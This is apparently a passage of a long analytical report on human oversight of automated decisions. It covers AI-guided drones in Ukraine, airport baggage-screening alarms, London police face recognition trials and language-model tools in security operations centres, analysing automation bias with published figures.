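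The claims get larger as others build on them. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that giving AI guidance to half of Ukraine's drones, about a million, would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if those million drones became four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise only 2.5-fold.

### Decoys, weather and cheap computers

Camouflage and decoys are mostly a problem for software that has to recognise targets. With simple last-stage guidance, the pilot decides whether a tank is real or inflatable, and the software only follows the target. CSIS says in one place that AI counters decoys and in another that decoys confuse both algorithms and people. Both may be true if developers keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its decoys, but CSIS gives no error rates.

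Another difficulty is that both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, so correctly recognising a T-72 does not establish which side it belongs to. Ukrainian pilots use a shared planning application to avoid friendly fire, but a drone searching for targets without a communications link can't receive updates from it.

Fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce what the cameras can see. The hardware is also basic. The Fourth Law's module, including its camera and computer, cost about $50 to $100 when CSIS described it, and many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video.

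One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones. According to ISW, he complained that the drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS, however, gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat. Better cameras and sellers' optimistic range claims could each explain some of the difference. In late 2026 The Fourth Law's drone still took over for the last 500 metres.

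### From the sceptics of 2025 to the front in 2026

ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale. The figures available at the time support this conclusion. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it acquired that year. ISW also considered such drones unlikely to replace ordinary FPV drones over the following months.

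The first conclusion is now out of date for last-stage guidance. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's drone, and Radio Svoboda's *Дрони зі штучним інтелектом (ШІ) на війні Росії проти України. Європа відстає?* cites a report by ISW itself that Ukraine had begun mass-producing FPV drones with AI. According to Defence Ministry figures in UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*, the armed forces use more than 70 systems based on AI or computer vision, and more than 200 companies make AI drones. The ministry wants every front-line drone to have such technology.

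These figures count products and companies, not attacks. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026), The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says Ukraine will produce over 7 million FPV drones this year. If 1% of them had last-stage guidance, that would be 70,000 drones, seven times the 2024 order, but pilots would still have to fly the other 99% all the way to the target. VTC News reports that fully human-piloted drones remained the majority and caused most of the casualties, so ISW's prediction was largely correct.

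The later reports are much less conclusive about drones that choose their own targets. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year, which implies he does not think it generally does so yet. Azhnyuk likewise describes drones that designate their own targets as "some years in the future".

### What the operator can still stop

The operator's control changes several times during one flight. The first four rows of the table are based on VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system that CSIS describes in detail.

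| Stage | What the operator can judge | What the operator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight to the area | Signal strength and jamming | Steer, turn back, or fix the course and speed to cross a jammed zone |
| Search and lock | What the target is and who is near it, as far as the video shows | Refuse to lock on |
| After the lock, link working | Whether the scene has changed | Make small corrections to the course |
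| After the lock, link lost | Nothing | Nothing |
| Autonomous search without a link | Only what was known before launch | Choose the area and types of target in advance |

The operator is in the loop until the drone locks onto its target. After that, the operator may still be on the loop while the link works. CSIS says that current practice lets operators override autonomous functions, but the only intervention it describes for VGI-9 after a lock is slightly adjusting the course. Once the link fails, the operator is neither in nor on the loop.

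ARI, an American advocacy group, points out that the strongest military argument for autonomy is the risk of losing the link to the operator, which is also when nobody can recall the weapon. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. That might give a pilot time to look again before locking on, but it would not help with anything that changes after the link fails.

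The lock is therefore the most important decision, and software increasingly influences it too. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report, an unnamed speaker praises AI that detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a box around it even when "you" might not see it at all. A pilot who locks on to a box without being able to make out what is inside has only formally selected the target. If the box is wrong, the lock is a commission error that the pilot had no independent evidence to avoid.

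Short training may make this more likely. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying takes many hours of practice. A soldier who trains for half an hour may learn to lock on to a vehicle but would hardly have time to learn which vehicles not to attack.

### One operator, several drones

If pilots no longer have to fly the last stretch by hand, one person can in principle run several drones. RBC-Ukraine quotes Dmytro Sofyna, who heads a Ukrainian AI company, as saying that people are gradually moving from flying one drone to giving a task to a group of drones, and that algorithms can divide up the roles and routes within the group. CSIS wrote in 2025 that true swarms were still limited to small experiments.

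The difficulty is that several drones can find targets at nearly the same time. Suppose each drone finds one target at a random moment within the same ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to examine each target. With two drones, the chance that the second target appears while the operator is still examining the first is about 10%. The chance of at least one such overlap is 67% with five drones and over 99% with ten.

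The designers then have to decide what the second drone does. If it waits for approval, the operator stays in the loop, but the drone uses up its battery and the target may escape or a jammer may cut the link. If it attacks unless the operator objects, the operator is on the loop and may not have looked at the target. In the testimony reported by Military Times, Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm.

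An army could limit the problem by having each operator approve targets one at a time and launching the drones at intervals. In the same example, each drone would get a full review if the drones reached their targets at least 30 seconds apart. But the attack would lose some of its speed and surprise, which are among the main reasons for using a swarm.

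## Airport baggage screening and police face recognition

Baggage screeners and police officers also act on machine alerts within seconds. Unlike most drone pilots, they can often soon find out whether an alert was right, because someone opens the suitcase or asks the person for identification. Researchers therefore have better data on how these operators treat alerts than they have from any war.

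### A few seconds for each bag

At an airport checkpoint, an X-ray machine produces an image of each bag, often from two angles, and a screener decides whether the bag may contain a weapon or a bomb. Many airports allow at most 15 seconds per image, as Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger note in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022).

Newer machines also run explosives detection software, which draws a red frame around anything that could be explosive material. It doesn't detect guns or knives. Systems that meet the European standard for screening bags with laptops still inside flag about 75–90% of bombs and 6–20% of harmless bags.

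An airport can let the screener judge whether each alarm is right, which makes the software a decision-support system. Or it can give the screener no power to reject alarms and send every flagged bag to a second officer, who tests it for traces of explosive or opens it.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

A screener may work an entire career without seeing a real bomb. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, people detect fewer threats when threats are rare because they become less willing to call an image suspicious.

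This is partly reasonable because, as with radar alerts, the same suspicious sign is less likely to indicate a real threat when threats are rare. A screener who learns to let odd shapes pass will nearly always be right, but a threat missed this way could bring down an aircraft.

Airports counter this with threat image projection. The software inserts a prerecorded X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they found it. Airports also run covert tests, in which they send simulated threats through the checkpoint. Together, these methods raise the share of images with a threat to about 2–4%. At five seconds per bag, a screener who works for 20 minutes would see 240 bags and about 5 to 10 threats, instead of almost certainly none.

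Because the airport knows which images contain a projection, it can also count misses, which ordinary work rarely reveals, but only for the kinds of threat in the image library. If the software never put red frames on projected bombs, screeners would learn that every frame is a false alarm, so it would have to frame projected bombs about as often as it frames real explosives.

### Bombs inside laptops

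In their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues gave 100 professional screeners 384 images to judge, with 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images showed bombs, 16 showed guns and 16 showed knives, all hidden inside laptops or other appliances such as kettles. One group saw the electronics in separate trays and had no alarms. A second group also saw them in trays but had alarms. A third had alarms but saw the electronics inside packed bags, where hidden items are harder to see.

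In both groups that had alarms, the software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. The screeners knew its error rates and had practised on 56 images, with feedback after each. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | Electronics in trays | Electronics inside bags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged bombs that screeners let through | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners let through | 60% | 82% |
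| False alarms that screeners accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless unflagged images that screeners rejected | 9% | 3% |
| All bombs that screeners found | 54% | 39% |
| All harmless images that screeners rejected | 9% | 4% |

Both groups found fewer bombs than the 75% the software would have found alone. The alarms still helped, since the group without alarms found even fewer than the second group.

The screeners could tell true alarms from false ones to some extent. In the tray group, they accepted 58% of the true alarms and only 13% of the false ones. But the software was better than they were at finding these bombs, so rejecting so many true alarms counts as algorithm aversion. Huegli and colleagues attribute it to the "cry-wolf effect", in which people ignore alarms after many false ones. Only 12 of the 46 alarms (26%) were true, and at a real checkpoint the share would be far lower. The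 screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire did not significantly predict how they responded to the software.

The researchers also conclude that screeners relied on the software too much when it raised no alarm, because they missed most of the unflagged bombs. The evidence for this is weaker, since a screener may miss an unflagged bomb either out of trust in the software or because the bomb is hard to see. The experiment could not separate these explanations because it had no group that looked for the same bombs in packed bags without any alarms. Even with trays, the unaided screeners missed at least 46% of all bombs, so the aided screeners' 60% miss rate on unflagged bombs may not be much higher than it would have been without the software.

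Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports search every flagged bag, and their figures strongly support this. When bags contain electronics, the 12 bags with flagged bombs would all be searched, and screeners would find 18% of the other four bombs. Detection would rise from 39% to about 80%, assuming that the search always finds the bomb and that screeners examine unflagged bags as carefully as before. The share of harmless bags searched would rise from about 4% to 13%.

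At a checkpoint that handles 1,000 bags an hour, that would mean about 130 unnecessary searches instead of 35, which helps explain why some countries still leave the decision to the screener. The number of unnecessary searches should fall as the software improves. The researchers expected computed tomography scanners, which build three-dimensional images, to bring the false-alarm rate below 5%.

### What the screener adds

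Screeners are much more useful when they can see the threat for themselves. In an earlier experiment, the same team tested 122 screeners with software of varying quality (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*). Alarms helped little where screeners already did well unaided, but good software helped a lot where they did badly. How often screeners followed the alarms depended on the share that were correct. The team advises airports to give screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when fewer than half are correct.

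In another experiment, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners on images of passengers' bags with digitally added threats. The software again flagged 75% of the bombs, but this time the screeners found 90–93% of them, typically in three to four seconds. Even if the screeners accepted every true alarm, they must have found at least 60–72% of the bombs that the software missed.

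This is evidence against a general habit of trusting the software whenever it raises no alarm. The bombs were probably much easier to recognise than those built into laptops. Other conditions were also favourable, since 24% of the images contained a threat and the researchers excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates.

The 2025 experiment also tested misplaced alarms, in which the software put its red frame around a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. Screeners who received these alarms missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives than screeners whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. They may have examined the framed object, decided the alarm was false, and stopped searching.

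That cannot be the whole explanation. One group received half as many misplaced alarms as another but missed about as many knives. If each misplaced alarm had affected only the bag it appeared on, the first group's knife detection should have fallen only about half as much. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners adapted better when every false alarm was of the same kind. Searching every flagged bag would also help, because an officer who opens the bag can find a knife that the software was not designed to detect.

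### From a camera to a stop in the street

In live face recognition, police point cameras at a street and compare the people who walk past with a watchlist of photographs. The software converts each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to the photographs on a scale from 0 to 1. If a score passes a threshold, officers in a van or control room receive an alert with the camera image and the matching photograph. The officers decide whether the match is credible and, if so, radio a description to colleagues on the street, who stop the person and ask for identification. If the person has no documents, officers can use a mobile fingerprint scanner.

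This puts a human in the loop, partly because British data protection law generally forbids police from making a significant decision about someone by automated processing alone.

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of face recognition between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) tracks the alerts from the last six trials.

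| Step | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Alerts generated | 46 |
| Alerts left after excluding one repeat and three from before the street teams were ready | 42 |
| Judged not credible and dropped | 16 |
| Acted on | 26 |
| Person lost, usually in a crowd | 4 |
| Person stopped | 22 |
| Identity check showed the wrong person | 14 |
| Identity check showed the right person | 8 |

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate. That figure treats all 20 unverified alerts as mistakes. Eight alerts were certainly right and 14 were certainly wrong, so between 19% and 67% of the alerts were right. The true share was probably near the bottom of that range, because officers had rejected 16 of the unverified alerts, some of them because the two pictures showed people of different sexes or ethnicities. More certainly, 64%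 of the people the police stopped were the wrong ones. The Met attacked the findings, although it had earlier declined to respond to a draft.

### Accepting every alert, then rejecting nearly half

The officers in the control room rejected no alerts until midway through the third trial that Fussey and Murray observed. By then they had acted on seven consecutive alerts, six of which had led to the wrong person. This looks like automation bias, and the Met had encouraged it. Briefings stressed human judgement, but one officer also said the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

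Starting with the first alert they rejected, the officers rejected 16 of 35 alerts, and 7 of the 15 people they stopped had been correctly identified. They had presumably learned from the early mistakes, though the watchlists and locations had also changed.

Time pressure still pushed officers towards stopping people. Somebody who has walked past a camera can soon disappear, so officers sometimes radioed a description while still comparing the pictures. Each time, the street team tried to stop the person, even if the control room then decided that the match was wrong. At the last trial, officers adopted a policy of intervening whenever those in the van disagreed.

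Street officers at that trial also received the alerts directly on handheld devices, which the Met had intended partly as a second check. But they never turned down a stop that the control room wanted, so they prevented none of its mistaken stops, and they made several stops that it had rejected. They made the decisive choice themselves at least five times, and in three of those cases the person was the wrong one.

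However, a second check can recover a correct alert that the first check rejected. The control room had already dismissed one of the two people the street officers correctly stopped. In Soho, an officer left the van and stopped someone while colleagues were concluding that the age difference was too great, and that person was also on the watchlist. Alone, the control room would have missed at least one of the eight correct matches, and probably two.

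The London officers acted on 62% of alerts, while the airport screeners in the 2022 experiment accepted only about 18–25% of all alarms. Accuracy doesn't obviously explain the gap, since 26% of the screeners' alarms were correct and the London alerts may not have been much better. The screeners had practised with feedback and saw an alarm on about one image in eight. The officers had heard that the software was nearly infallible, and at one trial they received one alert in ten hours. They could also settle any doubt by asking for a name, though this put the burden on the person they stopped.

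A higher threshold might have prevented many of the wrong stops. The software sent an alert to the control room at a score of 0.55 or more, and Fussey and Murray list the scores for the 17 stops in the last four trials. All six stops with scores above 0.60 were correct, while nine of the other 11 were wrong. A threshold just above 0.60 would have avoided all nine wrong stops but also missed two correct ones. However, this threshold is chosen in hindsight, and 17 stops are too few to establish the best setting.

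Even a correct match can be useless if the watchlist is out of date. The police no longer wanted one of the eight people they had correctly matched. The error was in the record, as it was with the school in Minab.

### Ten false alerts in three million faces

The Metropolitan Police's recent figures are far better. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from September 2024 to September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* says the system wrongly flagged 10 people in that time, none of whom were arrested. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* adds that officers spoke briefly to six of them and did not stop the other four.

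Government Technology's *LFR leading to arrests in London* gives a false-alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the more than three million faces the cameras scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts gives a much higher rate. If each of the 962 arrests began with a separate alert, adding the 10 false alerts gives a total of at least 972, so at most about 1% of alerts were false. SE Londoner reports 0.56% for 2025, compared with 87.5% in 2020. Seven false alerts out of eight would give 87.5%, so the 2020 figure may be based on very few alerts.

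A trial by the British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, shows how much the two rates can differ. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the force's cameras scanned more than 500,000 faces between February and July 2026 and generated one alert, which was false. The trial cost more than £320,000.

| | Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Transport police, February to July 2026 |
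| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces scanned | More than 3 million | More than 500,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | About 0.0003% | Less than 0.0002% |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | About 1% at most | 100% |

The railway trial had a slightly lower rate of false alerts per face than the Met, yet its only alert was wrong. The rate per face is tiny even when most alerts are false, because nearly everyone who walks past a camera is not on the watchlist and causes no alert. It measures a passer-by's chance of being flagged by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If none of them do, every alert is false, however good the algorithm is.

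If 0.56% of alerts are wrong, or about one in 180, an officer would have little reason to doubt any particular one. The system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, and SE Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. If this account is right, they kept relying on the alert after seeing strong independent evidence against it.

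Eight of the 10 people in the Met's list of false alerts were black. Whether this reflects a bias in the software depends partly on who walked past the cameras. If 40% of the people passing had been black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of 10 only about 1% of the time, but at 60%, it would do so about 17% of the time.

### Police figures for 2026

The Met has continued to expand its use of live facial recognition. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

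At the Notting Hill Carnival in August, the system generated 214 alerts, which led to 121 arrests, the news site Arab48 reports. The police also identified 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. If those seven are among the 121 and each alert concerned a different person, the arrests and the identified sex offenders account for 200 alerts. The other 14 could include false alerts, people whom officers lost in the crowd, or people on the watchlist for other reasons.

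An alert that leads to no arrest isn't necessarily an error. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group that opposes the technology, points out that most people flagged in the Met's 2025 report were not wanted for arrest. This is a fair objection to describing the system as a way to catch wanted criminals, but it doesn't show that the matches were wrong.

Other forces claim similar accuracy. Greater Manchester Police say they have misidentified one person in more than a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. These are the forces' own counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has audited five forces and planned to audit the Met later in 2026. The audits described in its *Facial recognition in policing* check how forces govern personal data, and cannot replace an independent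 test of the algorithm's accuracy.

### The people the cameras missed

These figures don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The transport police's system scanned half a million faces and produced no correct alerts, which could mean that nobody on the watchlist used those stations or that the system missed everyone who did.

This also makes it hard to interpret a fall in false alerts. Suppose 100 people on the watchlist walk past. With a low threshold, the system might flag 90 of them and 40 other people. With a high threshold, it might flag 60 of them and one other person. The share of false alerts would fall from 31% to under 2%, but the police would miss 30 more people on the watchlist. Better software probably explains much of the Met's improvement since 2020, but the alert figures cannot show how much of that improvement involved missing more people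 on the watchlist.

Fussey and Murray saw a possible miss by the face recognition system in Soho. The system flagged a man at the edge of the camera's view only after he had walked all the way across it. If he was on the watchlist, the system had missed him as he crossed. Officers then lost him in a crowd of Christmas shoppers and could not confirm whether he was on the list.

Police could count misses much as airports do, by putting volunteers on the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. Fussey and Murray mention a trial in Berlin that did this. If 50 volunteers walked past a camera in London, the system flagged 40, and the officers accepted 36 of those alerts, the police would know that the software had missed 10 people and the officers another four.

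## Security operations centres and automated cyber defence

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and network for signs of an attack. Like baggage screeners, its analysts look for very rare threats among many harmless alerts. They also choose the response, such as disabling a user's account or isolating a computer from the network. Unlike a missile launch, these responses are usually reversible, so a centre can let software act first and have an analyst check afterwards.

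### From a sensor to a response

Sensors record events such as logins, downloads and connections to outside addresses, and software raises an alert when the records match a rule. A central system collects the alerts on one screen. A junior analyst triages them, deciding which deserve investigation, and passes the worrying ones to more experienced colleagues. If those colleagues find an attack, they contain it, for instance by isolating the affected computer, and then work out what the attacker did.

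Software already handles some of these steps alone. Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that a router at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois has automatically blocked addresses linked to certain alerts since 2020. More complicated responses usually follow a playbook, a fixed list of steps for a familiar kind of alert. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes playbook automation as limited and says that assistants built on language models generally keep an analyst in the loop.

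*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. One of them, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, said it already used a language model to automate parts of its security response. For example, the model helped triage alerts about an account that logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

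### 74,000 alerts a day for a team of nine

Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that NCSA's network monitoring generated between April 2018 and July 2022, an average of about 74,000 a day. The centre has nine staff. Reviewing each alert for one minute would require more than 150 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. About 49% were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detects the activity its rule describes but the organisation has a legitimate reason for that activity. At least another 27% were failed attacks. So at least three-quarters of the alerts were correct in a narrow sense.

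Software often lacks the knowledge of the organisation needed to recognise a benign trigger. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. If the model had been able to isolate computers, it might have stopped the backups.

The 0.01% comes to roughly 12,000 alerts, but there were only 11 successful attacks in the period, four of which the network alerts could not have revealed. One attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder got into a single server, and about 1,100 alerts followed, nearly all of them about what the compromised server did next. An analyst could have missed most of these and still discovered the attack, though perhaps later.

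The intruder connected to the server at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded files to it at 3:44. At the centre's average rate, about 100 alerts would have arrived in those two minutes, so an analyst had almost no chance of stopping the download. Analysts later blocked access to and from the server. One intrusion can't show how fast attackers usually are, or whether they are getting faster. But in this case, requiring human approval would have been too slow to stop the download, though still useful for the later steps.

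Analysts have mixed feelings about handing such decisions to automated systems. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and 18 agreed that automated systems could not carry out detection and preliminary analysis alone.

The same paper describes how this distrust may have harmed the American retailer Target in 2013. A newly installed tool detected malware designed to steal customers' card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this was not unusual, because most centres avoid automatic actions that could disrupt the business. Earlier false alarms may have given Target's staff some reason to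 reject the tool's correct advice.

### What analysts ask a language model

Language models could help analysts by explaining an alert instead of deciding how to respond to it. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 while working between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, with analysts typically asking what a command found in the records would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% were about code.

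Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of their queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and want to keep the decision for themselves. That may be right, but the model often lacked the information it needed for a good verdict, and the analysts presumably knew this. It had no access to the centre's internal systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

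GPT-4's explanations of commands often also pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next. An analyst who asks what a command does, and reads that it attempts to log in without a password, hardly needs to ask whether it is malicious. The 4% figure therefore understates how much the model may have influenced decisions.

The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether the analysts' decisions improved. Participation was voluntary, and one analyst wrote about a sixth of the queries while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. GPT-4 is several generations old, and analysts may ask newer models to do more.

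*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an experiment on the quality of incident summaries, involving 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or introduced errors, while those that analysts wrote with the model could save effort and read better.

Practitioners worry that people will stop checking the model's output. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, participants rated over-reliance the highest of the five risks presented to them, above even the model's tendency to make things up. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. The manager with the backup problem said that when the model works well, somebody skips a review because that is easier, and then skips it "again and again".

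Most interviewees wanted the models to lean towards false alarms, so that a person would look at anything doubtful. That would add to the already large number of alerts. It also assumes that analysts check alerts more carefully than they check activity the models have classified as harmless.

### Wrong verdicts on phishing emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial at Microsoft that tested this assumption. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, and employees report suspicious ones to their security team. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 reported emails. One group of 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent and a short explanation, while a control group of 52 worked without the agent. The remaining 59 saw the emails the agent had classified as malicious first, but did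 not know that an AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono included two false verdicts in each analyst's set, one marking a harmless email as malicious and the other marking a phishing email as harmless, both with plausible explanations. Analysts who saw the verdicts also read that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

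| | Saw the AI's verdict | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing emails correctly flagged by the AI: analysts called them malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless emails correctly cleared by the AI: analysts called them harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless emails wrongly flagged by the AI: analysts called them malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Phishing emails wrongly cleared by the AI: analysts called them harmless | 46% | 17% |

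Analysts who saw a false all-clear missed the phishing email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. This is a large effect among professionals, although the trial excluded 13 people across its three groups who scored below 40%. The analysts who saw the false all-clear could examine the email itself, so they could have recognised it as phishing, as most of the control group did.

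For false alarms, the difference was 6 percentage points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. The trial was too small to establish that, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +25 points. Still, the analysts spent longer on malicious emails with the agent's help, which fits the idea that people look harder after a warning and relax after an all-clear.

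Effort may be part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment on a different task, in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Disagreeing with an all-clear also takes a phishing analyst extra work, because they have to find something wrong with the email, while agreeing takes one click.

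The analysts' trust in the all-clears may have been justified overall. In a set of 25 emails, the agent's help prevented about four false alarms on average and caused about 0.3 extra misses, or one miss for every 14 false alarms avoided. The trial awarded four points for recognising a phishing email and one for recognising a harmless one, so under that scoring the help was a net benefit. A company that could lose its customer data to one successful phishing email might weigh the two mistakes very differently. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out that few experiments have tested how analysts respond to a system's signals when one kind of error is more harmful than the other.

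### Closing alerts without review

Microsoft's product goes further and closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so no analyst sees them. Bono's best-known result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. This assumes that analysts skip the closed emails and that the agent makes no mistakes. With an agent that is right about 80% of the time, the figure falls to about five. Around four-fifths of the gain came from not looking at the closed emails, so most of it comes from the agent's autonomy rather than its advice.

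Bono, a Microsoft employee, argues that having analysts review the emails the agent cleared would achieve little because analysts mostly agree with the agent. But analysts caught 54% of the phishing emails that the agent had supposedly cleared by mistake.

Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are phishing, and that the agent flags 96 of those along with 24 harmless ones. Analysts who review only the 120 flagged emails will confirm about 84 phishing emails in under six hours. If they also review the 880 cleared emails, they will find about 13 more, but this will take another 26 hours, or two hours for each phishing email. (These sums use the trial's average times of 2.8 minutes for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one. The paper labels them as seconds, which would be too short to open the files.)

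Bono is right that a full review is expensive but wrong that it offers little protection, since it would raise detection from 70% to about 81%. The figure of 13 may be optimistic, because Bono made the planted mistakes from emails that the agent had judged correctly, and the agent's real mistakes are probably harder to spot. A centre could at least estimate how many phishing emails the agent lets through by reviewing a random sample of the cleared emails.

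A closed alert is easy to reopen, but only if somebody notices that it was closed by mistake. Employees whose computers are wrongly isolated from the network call the help desk within minutes, but nobody may notice a wrongly closed phishing alert until the attacker does something more visible.

### When to isolate a computer automatically

Practitioners disagree about automated responses. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that automated actions are too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A manager warned that isolating a critical server by mistake disrupts the business. These views are compatible if the three had different systems in mind.

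Suppose a security operations centre receives an alert about an intruder on a computer, and an analyst needs 30 minutes (an invented figure) to check it. The centre can isolate the computer at once and reconnect it if the alert is false, or leave it connected until the analyst has finished. Isolation interrupts work for half an hour whether or not the alert is right, while waiting does harm only if the attack is real.

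| | Laptop | Hospital server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the alert is right | 30% | 30% |
| Damage during the wait if the attack is real | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting | $6,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of 30 minutes offline | $50 | $500,000 |
| Isolate at once if the chance of a real attack exceeds | 0.25% | 50% |

When security software automatically isolates a laptop from the network, the owner loses half an hour, so automatic isolation is worthwhile even if only one alert in 400 is right. Isolating a hospital server cuts staff off from patients' records and medication orders. A technician can reconnect the server in seconds, but nobody can undo the harm to a patient who received the wrong drug in the meantime. If an alert has a 30% chance of being a real attack, the hospital should wait for an analyst to review it before isolating the server, even though an attack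 on the server would do 50 times as much damage as one on the laptop.

Whether to isolate the server at once depends on the strength of the evidence and the speed of the attacker. If a second, independent sensor raised the chance of a real attack to 90%, immediate isolation would be the better choice. If the intruder could do $2 million of damage in the same half hour, the threshold for isolation would fall to 25%, and the original alert would be enough to justify it.

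A narrower response may avoid the dilemma. Suppose the software cuts the server's connections to the outside world but leaves the wards connected. If this costs $20,000 for the half hour and prevents 80% of the damage, it would prevent $240,000 of damage on average, so the hospital could reasonably automate this step and leave full isolation to a person.

A centre also needs evidence of how likely an alert is to be right. At NCSA, the average alert would have fallen far short of even the laptop's threshold. A centre should therefore automate isolation only for kinds of alert whose past accuracy it has checked.

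### When one mistake reaches every computer

Automated defences can make the same mistake on many computers at once, which the laptop example does not account for. In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee distributed an update that mistook an essential Windows XP file for a virus. Its software automatically quarantined the file on computers around the world, and many of them lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

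Restoring one file is a simple repair, but a computer without a network connection can't download the correction. Technicians had to go to many of the machines and fix them by hand. An action is reversible in practice only if it leaves the means of reversing it intact, so software that isolates a laptop should keep open the one connection the centre needs to release it.

A faulty rule can also make a cheap mistake expensive by repeating it. If it isolated 10,000 laptops for half an hour each, it would cost $500,000, as much as taking the hospital server offline. But the help desk could not release that many laptops in half an hour. If releasing them took ten hours, each false isolation would cost $1,000 instead of $50, and the threshold for isolating a laptop would rise from 0.25% to 5%.

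A centre can guard against this by limiting how many computers the software may isolate before a person must approve more. With a limit of 20 laptops, a faulty rule would cost about $1,000 in the first half hour. But if a real attack spread to a twenty-first laptop, the software could not isolate it until an analyst approved, so a centre with nobody on duty at night may need a higher limit than one staffed around the clock.

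## What classified and field records would show

Microsoft could measure how often analysts followed its phishing agent's wrong verdicts because it knew the correct verdict for every email, what each analyst had seen and what they decided. Nobody has published comparable records for a military targeting or air-defence system. Some probably exist but are secret, and others may never have been created because nobody checked what the target really was.

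### What to record about each decision

To measure automation bias in real operations, investigators have to reconstruct ordinary decisions as well as disastrous ones. For each decision they need:

- the machine's recommendation and its stated confidence
- what the operator saw before deciding, including which files they opened
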